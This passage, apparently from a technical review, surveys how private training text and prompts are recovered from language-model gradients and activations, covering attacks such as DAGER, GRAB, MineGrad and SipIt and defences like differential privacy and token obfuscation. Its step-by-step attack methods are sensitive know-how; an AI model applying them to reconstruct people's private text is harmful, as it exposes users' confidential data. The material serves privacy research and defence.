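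Gupta and colleagues tested FILM on the smallest GPT-2, with batches of up to 128 sentences from Wikipedia text and the Enron emails. In the main experiment, they tried to recover only one sentence per batch, even from batches of 128. Recovery was nearly perfect when the batch held a single sentence and got worse as batches grew.

They also repeated the search with penalties for phrases it had already found. For batches of 16, after 100 repetitions, 34% of the original sentences had a generated counterpart with a ROUGE-L above 0.25, but only 7% of the generated sentences met this threshold. Sentences can meet this low threshold even when their details differ. One original reported a man's death in a plane crash in March 1959 on the way to Bangui, while its counterpart described a plane crash in April 2015 on the way to Guadalcanal, which it placed in Puerto Rico.

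The model's predictions can fill gaps in a reconstruction with false details. In FILM's best reconstructions of an Enron sentence about the dismissal of the company's finance chief, his partnerships cost $35 million with a batch size of 16 and more than $1 billion with a batch size of 128.

FILM also benefits from memorisation, because the model that guides its search is being trained on the private text. In one test on Wikipedia sentences, the average ROUGE-L rose from 0.41 with the original GPT-2 to 0.53 after further training on the clients' data. Part of FILM's success is therefore closer to extracting memorised text from the model than to inverting gradients.

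A client can block FILM by freezing the embedding matrix, so that it never computes or sends the matrix's gradient. Freezing raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 11.40 to 11.48 for a pretrained GPT-2, but from 27 to 119 for a GPT-2 trained from scratch, because its embeddings remained random. The defence does not stop attacks that use other layers' gradients.

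### Exact recovery with DAGER

DAGER uses the gradients of the first two attention layers and needs no language model, labels or text lengths. It relies on the span test, which checks whether a candidate activation fits a layer's gradient. The test works as long as the batch has fewer than *d* tokens, where *d* is the model's width.

The attacker first tests every token in the vocabulary at every position against the first layer's gradient. In GPT-2, the input vector to this layer at each position depends only on the token and its position, so the attacker can compute it without knowing the rest of the text. For texts of up to 30 tokens, this takes 30 × 50,257, or about 1.5 million, tests. The attacker keeps a token as a candidate for a position if its input vector is less than 0.00001 from the span of the gradient. The last position with any candidates gives the length of the longest text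 in the batch.

These lists do not show which tokens come from the same sequence. Suppose a batch contains "My father takes warfarin" and "The storm closed two roads", with one token per word. The list for position 1 contains "My" and "The", and the list for position 2 contains "father" and "storm". The attacker runs all four combinations through the first layer and tests each resulting activation at position 2 against the second layer's gradient. Attention in the first layer mixes information from the first word into that activation, so only "My father" and "The storm" pass.

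The attacker extends the two surviving beginnings with every token on the list for position 3, tests the results, and repeats this for each later position. At position 5, no extension of "My father takes warfarin" passes the test, while "The storm closed two" continues with "roads". When no beginning can be extended, the attack stops and returns the best complete texts.

The search is quick because attention in a text-generating model is causal, so the attacker can discard a wrong beginning without testing its continuations. For 32 texts of 12 tokens, with 32 candidates at each position, there are 32¹², or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences, but extending 32 surviving beginnings with 32 candidates at each of 12 positions takes only about 12,000 tests. In practice the lists contain up to ten times as many candidates as there are texts, which raises the number of tests by the same factor.

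*DAGER* reports that the computation needed to rebuild the sequences is proportional to P³B³d², where P is the length of the longest text, B is the number of texts and d is the model's embedding dimension. In models such as Llama, whose first layer receives no position information, every token in the batch is a candidate at every position, and the computation grows with P⁴.

The main experiments used 100 batches per setting, from models learning to classify sentences. This task is harder to attack than next-token prediction, where the texts themselves are the targets. On GPT-2, DAGER recovered batches of up to eight texts almost perfectly. When GPT-2 trained on next-token prediction instead, the scores were again above 99. Only the last token of each text was missing, because it is used only as a target, never as input. The attack also recovered single texts from Llama-3 70B, the largest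 model tested, with a ROUGE-1 of 99.9.

### Encoder models

Because BERT's activations depend on the whole text, the attacker can't test the beginning of a sequence on its own and has to search over complete sequences. With a batch of one, each position has only one candidate, so no search is needed. For texts of 20 tokens, a batch of two gives about a million combinations, a batch of four about a trillion, and a batch of eight about 10¹⁸.

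To shorten this search, DAGER uses the end-of-text tokens to find each text's length, recovers the shortest text first, and then removes that text's tokens from the lists. It also keeps only as many candidates per position as there are texts, and tries at most 10 million combinations for each length.

The table gives *DAGER*'s ROUGE-2 scores on Rotten Tomatoes.

| Texts in batch | LAMP on BERT | DAGER on BERT | LAMP on GPT-2 | DAGER on GPT-2 |
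|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 | 100 | 9.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 96.5 | 0.9 | 100 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 50.1 | 0.9 | 99.3 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 99.9 |

On BERT, the scores fall sharply once the number of combinations far exceeds 10 million. They stay higher for shorter texts, with a ROUGE-2 of 49 for batches of eight CoLA sentences.

Running times show the same contrast. For 100 batches of eight Rotten Tomatoes texts, DAGER took 3.5 hours on GPT-2 and 195 hours on BERT. LAMP took 67 hours on GPT-2 and 83 on BERT, and TAG took about 10 and 11.

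### Where exact recovery breaks down

On generating models, the limit is the total number of tokens in the batch. These are *DAGER*'s ROUGE-2 scores for larger batches.

| Model and width | Dataset | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (768) | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14.6 |
| GPT-2 (768) | Rotten Tomatoes | 99.9 | 97.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large (1,280) | Rotten Tomatoes | 99.8 | 99.9 | 38.1 | 0 |
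| Llama-2 7B (4,096) | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.8 | 99.7 |

The model's width divided by the number of texts limits the average number of tokens per text, which explains most of this table. With 64 texts, GPT-2's limit is 12 tokens. CoLA sentences usually have four to nine words and fit, while Rotten Tomatoes texts have 10 to 27 and mostly don't. With 128 texts, the limit falls to six tokens, and recovery fails on CoLA too. GPT-2 Large has a limit of 20 tokens in a batch of 64, and the attack recovers some of the batches. Llama-2's limit is still 32 tokens in a batch of 128.

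The attack can therefore recover larger batches from a wider model, but it takes longer. It took about five hours on a batch of 128 Rotten Tomatoes texts with Llama-2, and at most about eight minutes on any batch with GPT-2.

Length alone does not prevent a text from being recovered. On GPT-2, with single texts from European Court of Human Rights cases cut to 512 tokens, DAGER scored 100 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, while LAMP scored 10 on ROUGE-1.

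Once the gradient reaches full rank, every token passes the span test. DAGER then discards the 20 weakest directions, so that the span no longer covers the whole space, and keeps the candidates that fit best. On GPT-2 with 128 CoLA sentences, this raised ROUGE-1 from 0 to 30. With 64 short film-review extracts, where only some batches reached full rank, it raised ROUGE-1 from 75 to 93. Recovery is therefore partial near the full-rank limit, and the attack recovers almost nothing from batches well beyond it.

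### Large batches as mixtures of sentences

Li and Li's method, SOMP, keeps a pool of up to 3,200 tokens that fit the gradient well, so it doesn't need a decisive test for each token. A beam search guided by the second layer's gradient then assembles the tokens into many candidate sentences.

Only a few of these candidates can be in the batch. SOMP computes the full gradient *gᵢ* of each candidate and looks for weights αᵢ such that

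g ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ gᵢ, with at most B of the αᵢ different from zero

where *g* is the observed gradient and B the number of texts. A solution with so few non-zero weights is called sparse. Trying every set of B candidates would take too long, so SOMP uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one sentence at a time.

Suppose three candidate sentences have the gradients (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 0), and the observed gradient is (2, 3, 2), the sum of the first two. The attacker scores each sentence by taking the dot product of its gradient with the observed gradient and dividing by the length of the sentence's gradient vector. The scores are 2.68, 3.48 and 2.85, so the attacker picks the second sentence. Its best weight on its own is 1.1, which leaves a remainder of (2, −0.3, 0.9). The first and third sentences score 2.19 and 1.80 against this remainder, so the attacker adds the first. Refitting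 both weights gives 1 and 1, with no remainder.

SOMP works beyond the span test's limit because 16 long reviews contribute only 16 gradients, even if they contain more tokens than the model has dimensions. Its weak point is the list of candidates, because if the beam search missed a sentence, the last stage can only choose something similar. With batches of eight long reviews, widening the beam from 2 to 12 raised SOMP's score from 37 to 79.

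The table compares the two attacks on GPT-J-6B. The long reviews come from IMDB, a film website, and Li and Li cut them off at 512 tokens.

| Texts in batch | DAGER, long reviews | SOMP, long reviews | DAGER, CoLA | SOMP, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 72.0 | 93.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 96.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 | 87.8 | 94.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 89.7 |

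The scores for one to eight texts are ROUGE-2. Li and Li label the scores for 16 texts ROUGE-L, but most of the numbers they publish under that label match the ROUGE-2 scores in their appendix, so the last row is probably ROUGE-2 too.

SOMP's advantage is small for single texts and short sentences, and large when several long reviews share a gradient. In one batch of eight, DAGER returned the same text for two different reviews. SOMP separated them, though it sometimes repeated a word or a closing phrase. Removing the final selection stage hurt SOMP more than removing any other part.

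The size of SOMP's advantage over DAGER is less certain than SOMP's own scores, because Li and Li used their own version of DAGER, which behaves differently from the original. On GPT-J, its score had already dropped to 72 for batches of two long reviews, although the span test should still work well there, since two reviews contain at most 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the model's 4,096 dimensions. On GPT-2, it still had a ROUGE-1 of 68 for batches of eight long reviews. Eight reviews averaging 96 tokens would fill GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the original attack recovered almost nothing beyond that point.

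SOMP is not always faster than DAGER. On GPT-2 with batches of 16 long reviews, SOMP took 11 to 22 minutes per batch, depending on the beam width, while DAGER took 19. On single CoLA sentences, SOMP took 7 or 8 seconds and DAGER took 3.

Because of the 512-token cut-off, the results also cover only texts of up to about a page, although a batch of 16 could contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice GPT-J's width. With longer documents, the beam search would have more chances to discard the correct sentence before the final stage could select it.

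## Gradient attacks under realistic training conditions

The attacks in the previous section mostly worked under conditions that favour the attacker. Clients trained without dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network at each training step. They usually trained the embeddings too, and sent full-precision gradients after a single step. Many attackers also knew each text's label and length. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, report that gradient inversion is widely thought to work on text only under impractical settings, and argue that this view comes from weak attacks. Researchers have since relaxed most of these conditions, usually one or two at a time.

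### Dropout and frozen embeddings

Dropout sets randomly chosen values between layers to zero, often 10% of them, and picks new ones at each step. The server doesn't know which values the client set to zero (the dropout mask). Even if it guessed the private text exactly, its copy of the model would produce a different gradient from the client's, so gradient matching would reject the correct text.

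GRAB, the attack that Feng and colleagues developed, treats the mask as one more unknown. The attacker is honest-but-curious and knows the dropout rate and where in the model dropout applies. If *g* is the observed gradient, the attacker looks for

x\*, y\*, m\* = arg min over x′, y′, m′ of ‖ g(x′, y′, m′) − g ‖

where x′, y′ and m′ are the trial embeddings, labels and mask. The mask starts at random, and the attacker adjusts its entries by gradient descent along with everything else, keeping each between 0 and 1. The distance combines squared and absolute differences, as in TAG.

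After up to 2,000 of these steps, the attacker turns the embeddings into tokens and reorders them with beam search. At each position, the attacker tries every token recovered for that sentence and keeps the four versions whose gradients are closest to the observed one. The choices include the padding token, a filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long, so a sentence can end early. The next round of adjustment starts from the reordered text, and there are up to five rounds. Unlike LAMP, GRAB doesn't need a separate language model to judge word order.

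With dropout off and trainable embeddings, GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the text, as measured by ROUGE, and beat the best earlier attack by up to 28.9 points. With dropout on and frozen embeddings, its largest lead was 48.5 points. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for single CoLA sentences under these harder conditions. For LAMP, it shows the better of two versions.

| Attack | BERT-base | BERT-large, default search settings | BERT-large, tuned search settings |
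|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 75.9 | 17.3 | 76.4 |
| GRAB without mask learning | 76.9 | 14.3 | 64.6 |
| GRAB with mask learning | 87.7 | 70.2 | 84.8 |

Learning the dropout mask helps the attack in every column. But dropout protects less than LAMP's score of 17 on BERT-large suggests, because LAMP reached 76 with better search settings and dropout still on.

GRAB's ROUGE-1 on CoLA fell to 55 for batches of 32 and 40 for batches of 128. Unexpectedly, its score of 55 for batches of 32 was higher than the 32 it scored at that batch size under the easier conditions, perhaps because the adjustable mask gives the search more ways to approach the observed gradient. The scoring is also generous for large batches, because Feng and colleagues compared each original sentence with its closest match anywhere in the recovered batch, so one reconstruction can count for several originals.

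Raising the dropout rate on the client ruins the model before it stops the attack. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the model's Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is no better than guessing. At a rate of 0.4, the coefficient fell to 0, but GRAB still recovered a large part of the text.

### Unknown lengths and labels, and several steps per update

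Balunović and colleagues proposed trying every combination of labels and lengths, but this becomes impractical as the batch grows. GRAB estimates the labels during the search and needs only the length of the longest text, which an attacker can guess by trial and error. On batches of eight CoLA sentences, GRAB's ROUGE-2 was 35 when the attacker knew all labels and lengths and 44 when they knew only the longest length. Fixing the lengths seems to have hindered the search, because a long sentence was cut off if the attack was rebuilding it in a short sentence's place.

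Feng and colleagues did not relax the last condition, one step per update. In many federated systems, a client takes several steps before it sends anything. Suppose it takes two plain gradient steps with step size η, on batches whose inputs to the first attention layer are Z₁ and Z₂. The weights of that layer change by

−η (Z₁ᵀ D₁ + Z₂ᵀ D₂)

If the client trains nothing before this layer, Z₁ and Z₂ depend only on the texts. For the span test, the update then looks like the gradient of one batch containing both sets of texts, so the two steps together must contain fewer than *d* tokens. Deeper layers are harder to attack because their inputs shift as the weights change, and the server doesn't see the intermediate weights. An attacker who matches gradients would have to simulate every step.

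### Why LoRA gradients reveal less

Clients often can't afford to train all the weights of a large model. LoRA keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

Y = Z (W + AB)

A has *d* rows and *r* columns, and B has *r* rows. The rank *r* is typically between 1 and 64. When *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 32, A has 131,072 entries, while a square matrix W of the same width has almost 17 million.

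The first small matrix, A, receives the inputs Z and produces ZA. By the chain rule, the error signal for ZA is DBᵀ, where D is the error signal for Y. The gradient of A is therefore

G_A = Zᵀ (D Bᵀ)

This matrix has *r* columns, so its rank is at most *r*, however many tokens the batch contains. Each column is a weighted sum of all the input vectors. If the batch has at most *r* tokens and the rows of DBᵀ are linearly independent, the columns span the same space as the inputs and the span test works as before. If the inputs span more than *r* dimensions, some lie outside the span of the columns, and the test wrongly rejects the corresponding tokens.

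With *r* = 1, the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and error signals 2 and 1 give a gradient with a single column, (2, 1, 3). Neither input is a multiple of this column, so both correct tokens fail. By contrast, every token passes when a batch fills all the dimensions of a full gradient. LoRA also usually starts with B at zero, which makes the first gradient of A zero.

The results in *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) fit this argument. On 16-token texts, DAGER's recovery fell sharply once the rank dropped below 16.

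### Recovery from LoRA gradients

A low rank in one matrix doesn't rule out other attacks, because a model has LoRA matrices in many layers and gradient matching can use them all. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) considers an honest-but-curious server, or an eavesdropper, that sees each client's gradient separately. The attack matches gradients while penalising trial embeddings that lie far from the span of the first layer's gradient. It then orders the recovered tokens by choosing, for each position in turn, the token that brings the partial sentence's gradient closest in direction to the observed gradient.

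The table gives ROUGE-2 scores for batches of four texts. The LoRA results use SLoRA, a version of LoRA for federated learning, at rank 32. The MIMIC-III texts are clinical notes cut to 256 tokens.

| Model and dataset | FedSpy-LLM, all weights trained | FedSpy-LLM, LoRA | DAGER, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, CoLA | 90.1 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| GPT-2, CoLA | 91.2 | 40.3 | 34.2 |
| Llama-2 7B, CoLA | 93.1 | 36.3 | 31.2 |
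| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 86.8 | 69.7 | 44.7 |
| GPT-2, MIMIC-III | 81.8 | 62.7 | 48.2 |

LoRA reduced recovery in every row without preventing it. FedAdapter, a method that trains small extra layers instead, usually reduced it further.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the mathematics. Four clinical notes can hold about a thousand tokens, far more than the rank of 32, yet both attacks scored higher on them than on short CoLA sentences. The penalty doesn't explain this, because with more than 32 independent inputs it can pull trial embeddings away from the correct ones. The paper also gives two ROUGE-1 scores, 63.6 and 91.2, for FedSpy-LLM on GPT-2 with 32 CoLA sentences and all weights trained. The second is identical to the score it reports for DAGER. The study is reasonable evidence that an honest-but-curious server can recover some text from LoRA gradients, but the exact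 rates need replication.

### Rounded and noisy gradients

Rounding the gradient or adding noise can make DAGER's span test reject correct tokens because its threshold is tiny, but loosening the threshold lets wrong tokens through.

TIGER, the attack of Kalikman and colleagues, uses the distance itself instead of a threshold. For a trial vector *v*, it computes

D(v, P) = ‖v − Pv‖

where P projects onto the subspace that the gradient reveals. A correct token has a distance of zero with an exact gradient and, ideally, a small distance with a slightly noisy one. The attacker adjusts the trial embeddings by gradient descent to reduce these distances over the first few layers, and only then converts them to tokens. An embedding that fits imperfectly can still end up nearest to the right token.

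In encoders, the attacker has to solve for all positions together, so the search could return a false solution that repeats a single well-fitting token everywhere. Kalikman and colleagues prevent this by also requiring the reconstructed activations to span the directions in the gradient.

TIGER and DAGER were both tested on passages from Wikipedia. On Gemma-3-4B, a text-generating model from Google, TIGER scored slightly higher than DAGER when clients sent unmodified gradients. With added noise, DAGER's scores fell to nearly zero, while TIGER's ROUGE-1 stayed above 70 up to a noise level of σ = 0.001. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, an encoder, TIGER reached a ROUGE-1 of 60 with batches of up to 16 texts. It also worked on gradients with reduced numerical precision.

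### How much noise amounts to a privacy guarantee

A noise level of 0.001 does not guarantee privacy by itself. In differentially private training, a client clips each text's gradient to a maximum length C, then adds random noise in proportion to C. The strength of the guarantee, measured by ε, depends on the ratio of noise to C, the number of steps, and how the client samples its texts. Apart from a small failure probability, adding or removing one text can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10.

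Feng and colleagues report ε for their noise tests, in which they trained BERT-base to classify CoLA sentences. A noise level of 0.001 corresponds to an ε of 11 billion, and 0.05 to 2.4 million. These values provide no privacy guarantee in practice. GRAB recovered substantial text at almost all the noise levels, which shows that noise this weak is a poor defence. Neither this result nor TIGER's success at σ = 0.001, reported without an ε, is evidence against differential privacy at a small ε.

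Noise lowered the model's Matthews correlation from 0.77 to 0.74 at the lowest noise level and to 0.25 at the highest. Noise hurts large models because it affects every entry of the gradient. In a gradient with 110 million entries, noise of 0.001 × C per entry, where C is the maximum gradient length after clipping, forms a vector about 10 times as long as C (√110,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10).

Meerza and colleagues also tested clipping with noise and still recovered text with a ROUGE-1 of 59 from batches of four film reviews. Their "ε = 0.3" denotes the clipping bound, though it could be mistaken for a strong privacy guarantee. The noise level was only 0.00001.

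Stronger noise is easier to tolerate when fewer weights are trained. In *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) trained only 592,130 of BERT's 108 million parameters for their accuracy tests, with values of ε from single digits to the thousands. At the same noise per entry, the noise vector is about a fourteenth as long as it would be if all the parameters were trained. Accuracy on film-review sentences still tended to fall as noise increased, though not at every step.

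ε has no direct everyday meaning, so Faustini and colleagues also compared noise levels by running attacks. Membership inference, which guesses whether a text was in the training data, was of little use. Reconstruction attacks were more informative because they generally weakened as the noise grew.

### Secure aggregation and servers that alter the model

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' gradients. It does not change the trained model, but the clients need extra computation and communication to mask their gradients.

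Under secure aggregation, an honest-but-curious server faces a much larger batch. Feng and colleagues point out that *m* clients with *b* texts each are equivalent to one client with a batch of *m* × *b*. If 100 clients contribute eight texts each, the server has to separate 800 texts, far more than in any of the experiments above. Meerza and colleagues exclude secure aggregation from their threat model.

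A malicious server can get around this protection. In MineGrad, the server sends clients an altered pretrained model and altered LoRA matrices. The altered layers pass each token's vector forward almost unchanged. Each column of the second LoRA matrix's gradient then contains mainly the token from one chosen position. A rank-4 matrix reveals only four tokens, but the server can target different positions in different layers, so four layers reveal 16.

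With 16-token texts and a rank of 4, Sami and colleagues recovered the text almost perfectly from BERT-base and two versions of RoBERTa, a related encoder, with BLEU scores of at least 98. Scores on BERT-large were 73 to 82. The attack recovered at least 98% of tokens from batches of eight texts and 42% to 52% from batches of 64. For a batch, it recovers a set of likely tokens for each position, so a further step would have to work out which tokens belong to the same text. The attack also worked when clients took a single local step with Adam, a common training method that rescales each gradient entry.

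To defeat secure aggregation, the server sends the altered LoRA matrices only to its target and sends all other clients matrices that produce zero gradients. The sum then equals the target's gradient. Sami and colleagues recovered all 16 tokens this way with up to 100 clients.

Researchers disagree about whether clients would notice the attack. Sami and colleagues argue that they may not, because devices often train in the background, for example while charging overnight, and the attack needs only one round. Kalikman and colleagues, discussing malicious-server attacks in general, argue that clients may detect them if they can inspect the model or the protocol. This argument applies strongly to MineGrad, which is not designed to keep the model accurate. The altered classifier assigns nearly every text to the same class, so a client could detect the alteration by testing it on a few labelled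 examples. Clients who compared the matrices they received would also discover the trick used against secure aggregation.

An older attack, Decepticons, similarly disables parts of the model so that the gradient exposes the first layer's inputs. Feng and colleagues note that its developers did not test it against active detection. A server could try to make the attack subtler by preserving the model's accuracy, but Sami and colleagues leave this to future work.

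Clipping stopped MineGrad in the reported tests, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 did not. Noise without clipping gives no formal privacy guarantee, because nothing limits how much a single text can change the gradient. But if a client clips by shrinking the whole gradient, the gradient keeps its direction, and an attacker who scaled it back up might still recover some text.

### Sending less of the gradient or changing the text

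Freezing the embeddings, which blocks FILM at little cost in a pretrained model, doesn't stop GRAB or FedSpy-LLM.

Pruning, in which the client sends only the largest gradient entries and sets the rest to zero, is also a weak defense against an attacker who adapts to it. Feng and colleagues removed 99% of the entries, which lowered the model's Matthews correlation to 0.45. GRAB still reached a ROUGE-1 of 86 on single sentences, because the attacker set the same entries of the trial gradient to zero. Without this adjustment, GRAB scored below 1, like the older attacks, so testing only unadapted attacks would have made pruning look almost perfect.

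Token obfuscation changes the text before the client computes a gradient. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes GHOST, a defence in which the client replaces each token with one that has a different meaning but a nearby embedding. It excludes other forms of the same word, such as "went" for "go", and tokens whose nearest neighbours suggest a similar meaning. A beam search then picks the substitutes whose activations are closest to those of the original text. The client trains on the substitutes, so even a perfect gradient attack returns the wrong words.

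The strongest attacks on GHOST recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens. Feng and colleagues report that models trained with GHOST performed comparably to models trained on the original text, with a best F1 score of 0.92 for classification (1 is perfect) and a best perplexity of 5.45 for text generation. GHOST also resisted attackers who knew the method and its settings. But unlike differential privacy, it sets no mathematical limit on what a future attacker could infer from the substitutes.

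## Recovering text from activations

A gradient combines all the texts in a batch, but a model computes activations for each text separately. In most systems that share activations, the recipient also gets a separate activation vector for every token, so an attacker doesn't have to work out which tokens come from the same text.

The recipient of the activations may be the server in split inference, an auditor who monitors one layer, or a peer in a decentralised system such as Petals, where each server runs some of a model's layers. Dong and colleagues point out that such a peer may need all the weights, because the system can assign it any layer. Someone who obtains a stored key-value cache gets vectors that the model computed directly from its activations.

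### Testing one token at a time

SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the model's weights up to the observed layer and that layer's activation at every position. It works from left to right, testing candidate tokens at each position until the recomputed activation matches the observed one. In the worst case, it tests the whole vocabulary at every position.

In practice SipIt tests far fewer tokens, because it uses a gradient to choose the candidates. It adjusts a trial embedding to reduce the mismatch, tests the token with the nearest embedding, and rules that token out if it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues tried this on 50 prompts of 10 tokens with Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with weights rounded to 4 bits. SipIt recovered every token after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. The average prompt took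 just under two minutes with Mistral and about nine with Llama. SipIt also recovered the random token sequences that made up a tenth of the prompts in a test on GPT-2, so it doesn't depend on the text being plausible.

### Adjusting the whole input

Other attacks adjust the embeddings of the whole prompt at once. In Embedding Recovery, one of Dong and colleagues' attacks, the attacker looks for

ŵ = arg min over w of ‖F(w) − h‖²

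where *h* is the set of observed activations and F(w) is the set that the trial embeddings *w* produce at the same layer. The attacker then replaces each embedding with the token whose own embedding points in the most similar direction.

This works well after a few layers but badly after many. By the chain rule, the gradient that guides the search is a product with one factor for each layer. If every layer magnified small changes tenfold, eight layers would magnify them a hundred million times. Dong and colleagues measured gradients with a length of about 10¹² at layer 8 of Llama-2. With gradients this large, the search tends to get stuck far from the right answer. At layer 16, Embedding Recovery had a token F1 of 8 on 200 short prompts.

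Token Basis Selection changes what the attacker adjusts. It writes each trial embedding as

w = α · arctan(zB)

where B is a fixed orthogonal matrix derived from the model's embedding table, and the attacker adjusts *z*. Dong and colleagues set α to 5/π, which keeps every entry of the embedding between −2.5 and 2.5. The arctangent also flattens out for large inputs, which damps the gradient when an entry grows. They also credit a smaller search, with 4,096 numbers per token instead of the 128,000 scores that an older attack adjusted. But Embedding Recovery adjusts 4,096 numbers per token too, so the improvement over it must come from the change of variables.

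The table gives results for Token Basis Selection on short prompts, with Llama-2 7B Chat as the target.

| Layer (of 32) | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

Recovery gets harder with depth, but this is only weak evidence that deep layers discard the text. The model computes layer 24 from layer 16, so layer 24 can't contain more information about the prompt than layer 16 does. Its token F1 was still higher. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the search stopped improving after 20,000 steps at layer 16 but continued to improve until step 30,000 at layer 24. At least some of the variation in recovery between layers therefore comes from the search. SipIt's running time on GPT-2, for prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

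### Simpler and more cautious searches

Fan and Wang showed that a simple attack can recover prompts from split inference when the client runs only a few layers. Their attack, ActInv, adjusts all the embeddings together, much as Embedding Recovery does, but measures the cosine distance between activations. From the activations after five layers, it recovered more than 98% of tokens for nearly all the Qwen3 and Falcon3 models they tested, which had up to 30 billion parameters. The lowest rate was about 92%, for Falcon3-1B. The prompts averaged 36 tokens in a set of general questions and 112 in a set of patients' messages to doctors.

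On Qwen3-8B, ActInv scored 99.5 on the average of token precision and recall, Token Basis Selection scored 88.3, and an attack that uses an auxiliary language model scored 98.5. All three took between seven and ten minutes per prompt. Fan and Wang also compared ActInv with SipIt on prompts cut to a tenth of their length, or about four tokens. The two were equally accurate, but SipIt took 4.9 minutes and ActInv took 0.8. Prompts this short give little evidence about speed on realistic prompts. Fan and Wang argue that SipIt's disadvantage grows with length because it processes the earlier tokens again at every position. An attacker could avoid much of that work by storing the results for the tokens already recovered.

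*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* tried a compromise between the two methods on the last layer of GPT-2 small. The attacker recovers one position at a time, as in SipIt, but first adjusts the embedding freely and then tests the tokens nearest to it. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, the attack recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. On a common set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the attack with 2,000 steps took 30.6 seconds per token.

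With the slower method, an attacker who has the weights can tell which reconstructions are right without seeing the originals, and can spend more time on the others. After choosing each token, the researchers ran it through the model and measured the remaining mismatch. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for reconstructions with an error than for exact ones, and it jumped at the first wrong token.

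### Long prompts

To test longer texts, Dong and colleagues tried to recover the 25 longest prompts in each of four datasets, two medical and two about programming, from activations in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. With the best settings, Token Basis Selection reached an average token F1 of 97.9 on mental-health questions, 96.7 on descriptions of symptoms, and between 92 and 95 on programming prompts. The longest prompt, a medical one of 4,112 tokens, scored 86.88, about ten points below its dataset's average.

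Many errors were close to the correct token. In one prompt, the attack returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend"; the embedding of "friend" was the third closest to the embedding the attack had recovered. Other errors were stray tokens from unrelated languages, which make a text harder to read but don't hide its meaning.

None of the long prompts were recovered exactly from Llama-3, but many were from other models. Dong and colleagues attacked the 50 longest programming prompts on Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in code, and exactly recovered 64% of those from one dataset and 50% of those from the other. They suspect that extra constants in Qwen's attention layers make its activations easier to invert, but testing this would require training a new model.

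The search is sensitive to its settings. On the mental-health prompts, a step size five times larger lowered the average token F1 from 91 to 79, and an even larger one made a reconstruction unreadable. An attacker can reduce this problem by trying several settings and keeping the result whose activations best match the observed ones.

### Learned inverters

An attacker who lacks the weights can train an inverter if they can obtain the target's activations for their own texts, as an auditor usually can. Dong and colleagues used T5-base, which several attacks on outputs also use, and added a projection that converts each activation into a vector T5 can process. The projection raised token F1 by 33 points on the middle layer of GPT-2.

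One inverter, trained on Instructions-2M, targeted the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out Instructions-2M prompts, it recovered 61% exactly, with a token F1 of 97. On prompts from NoRobots, a smaller collection of instructions written by people, it recovered 13% exactly, with a token F1 of 66. On synthetic system prompts, which averaged 177 tokens, it recovered none exactly, with a token F1 of 73. The system prompts were both longer and less like the training data, so this test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of dissimilarity.

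For long prompts, the inverter was trained on about 9,500 examples from NoRobots. It did well on mental-health questions but couldn't produce meaningful text for programming prompts. When one prompt contained a database table, the inverter filled the reconstruction with its marker for unknown tokens. The training data has to include the kinds of token that the attacker hopes to recover.

Learned inverters also make different mistakes from searches. They produce fluent text without stray tokens, but they can leave out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of a long prompt, and a reader might not notice. Token Basis Selection, by contrast, makes no assumption about the subject of the text and returns a token for every position.

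### Fine-tuned targets

An attacker can find out which public model a target descends from by training a small network for each public model to compress and rebuild that model's activations. Each network makes larger errors on activations from unrelated models. Dong and colleagues tested this method on 201 models, adapters and mixtures derived from Llama-3 and on 13 independent models, and it separated most of them. Combining the networks for Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 made identification almost perfect.

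The search did not work well even when the attacker knew the parent model. The table gives token F1 for Token Basis Selection when the attacker has only Llama-3-8B. In the last column, the attacker first fine-tuned their copy to imitate the target's activations.

| Target | Prompts | Llama-3-8B as published | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fine-tune of Llama-3 | Mental health | 32 | 43 |
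| Llama-3.1-8B | Mental health | 28 | 31 |
| Medical fine-tune of Llama-3 | Programming | 19 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 16 | 17 |

With the correct weights, the scores at the same step size were 91 on mental health and 76 on programming. Small differences between the models shift the recovered embeddings, so the nearest token is often the wrong one.

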